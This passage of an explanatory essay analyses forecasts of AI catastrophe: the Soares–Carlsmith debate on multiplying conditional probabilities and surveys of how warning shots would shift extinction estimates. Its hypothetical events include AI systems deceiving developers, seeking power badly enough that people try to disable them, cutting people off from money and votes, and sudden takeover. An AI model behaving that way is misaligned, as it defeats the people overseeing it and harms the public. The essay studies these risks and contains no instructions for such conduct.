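Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Soares thought people rarely adjust enough for this. He cited a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win. But a candidate who gets through the first few stages is probably better at campaigning than the forecaster assumed, so he is also more likely to get through the rest. Similarly, if misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, whatever allowed that to happen may also prevent correction.

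Soares concluded that probabilities for the later steps should often be extreme. His quick estimates for the damage condition and the correction premise were both 95%. His six estimates multiplied to about 69%, but he got 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version. He took the difference as a sign that he had not fully avoided the fallacy.

The superforecasters surveyed by Good Judgment show a similar gap. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate that all six were true was 1%. This gap doesn't prove they committed the fallacy, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products.

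Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many steps. He imagined someone predicting that on the next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought it would be right to split this prediction into steps and multiply the probabilities. But he added that even in this case, winning the lottery just before New Year's Day should make you start to wonder whether the person who made the prediction had some strange foresight.

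Carlsmith thought a good argument has as many steps as its subject requires and states any links between them. For example, if Trump's chances of winning depended mainly on his skill as a campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he was skilled and allow for the chance that he could win without that skill. Carlsmith thought the case for AI catastrophe needed at least about three steps: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people could be uncertain about each step for largely separate reasons.

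He agreed with Soares that people should become less uncertain about the later steps once the earlier ones have come true, and he suggested three things that might link them:

- AI capabilities might rise very quickly, or one developer or system might get far ahead of the others.
- Institutions might be generally incompetent.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, might be right about the subject in general.

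Unlike the other two possibilities, Yudkowsky being right need not involve a common cause. The difficulty of alignment does not make governments slow. But if his theory predicts both that alignment is hard and that the response will be poor, evidence that alignment is hard makes the theory more credible, including its prediction of a poor response.

Soares's objection is a good reason to look for these links, but it does not show how strong they are. In the example with 200 worlds, fully accounting for the selection effect raises the failure rate from 40% to 48%. The rate could reach 95% only if correction failed at least 95% of the time in some kind of world. Soares believes the real world is of this kind because he expects AI to become unstoppable soon after it becomes very dangerous and thinks institutions would waste a warning. Someone who rejects those two claims could accept everything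 he says about the fallacy and still give the correction premise a probability of about 50%.

If Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, replacing his 40% for the correction premise with Soares's 95% raises the chance of catastrophe from about 5% to about 12%. Their estimates differ by a larger factor on this premise, about 2.4, than on any other. But most of the gap between their overall estimates, 5% and 69%, comes from the other premises, especially the one about how hard it is to build safe systems, which Carlsmith put at 40% and Soares at 90%.

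Splitting an argument into steps can also make survival look too unlikely. To show this, Soares imagined someone who thought survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on whether all three are necessary. For example, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

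The same caution applies to correction, because some of its stages may be unnecessary and success at one can make success at another more likely. A complete shutdown could make retraining unnecessary, and a government that had diagnosed the problem and shut the systems down would probably be competent enough to restrict new ones.

### Forecasts that assume a warning shot

Forecasters have answered a closely related question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked two groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and how that probability would change if particular events happened first. The average probability of extinction was 17% among 11 experts concerned about AI risk and 0.25% among eight sceptical superforecasters.

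The table shows how many times more likely extinction would become, on average, if each event happened.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 1.9 | 13 |
| By 2030, a costly incident leads developers or experts to conclude that a leading AI system was deceptive | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an AI system, at a cost of over $5 million, because it sought power | 1.4 | 2.4 |
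| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Not asked | 23 |

All the numbers are above 1, so on average both groups would treat these events as bad news. But their estimates of the risk should rise somewhat even if warning shots help. An AI system that could cause extinction would probably seek power noticeably at some point, so most futures without any such incident are safe. Learning of an incident rules those futures out.

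For example, the experts gave the power-seeking event a 54% chance on average. If extinction could happen only if this event did, the event would multiply the risk by about 1.9 (1 divided by 0.54). The experts thought it would multiply the risk by only 1.4, and that without the event the risk would fall to 0.6 times its original level rather than to zero. They apparently thought AI could cause extinction without this kind of warning.

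The question about a million deaths is less useful here because it covers only cases where the response has already failed. It therefore leaves out the main way a disaster could reduce the risk.

The averages are also fragile. Only four to six experts answered each question. The superforecasters' average of 13 came almost entirely from one person, who would have raised the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven would on average not have changed their estimates. One strong opinion also produced much of the average of 23. In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered a future that combined the million deaths with three other alarming events, and their estimate of the risk rose by a factor of only 10.7. McCaslin and colleagues calculated that average differently, but adding three more alarming events should not have made the risk rise by less.

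Another project from the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, produced a more hopeful answer. It brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The researchers also asked about escalating warning shots, in which AI kills many people or causes great damage. The concerned group would lower its estimate of the risk if these happened, apparently because its members expected people to respond.

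Many of the same experts took part in both projects, yet one kind of warning shot raised their estimates and another lowered them. They may have expected deaths and destruction to provoke a stronger reaction than frozen bank accounts, or thought that recovery would be harder once AI systems controlled people's money and votes. The five experts who happened to answer the question about money and voting may also have had less faith in society's response than the others.

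The concerned group's answer can be consistent with the point that failure is more likely given the damage, because a disaster can serve as a warning only if people survive it. A takeover that succeeds at the first attempt meets the damage condition but leaves no chance to learn from it. If the concerned participants mostly feared sudden takeovers, a series of survivable disasters would be good news to them, even if governments learned only a little from each one.

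A survey could separate the evidence a disaster provides from the effects it has by asking for two forecasts about the same trillion-dollar loss, one in which the public learns immediately that misaligned AI was responsible and one in which a court order keeps that finding secret for two years. The loss would be equally strong evidence of weak institutions and dangerous systems in both cases, so most of the difference between the forecasts would come from the expected effect of the public's reaction.
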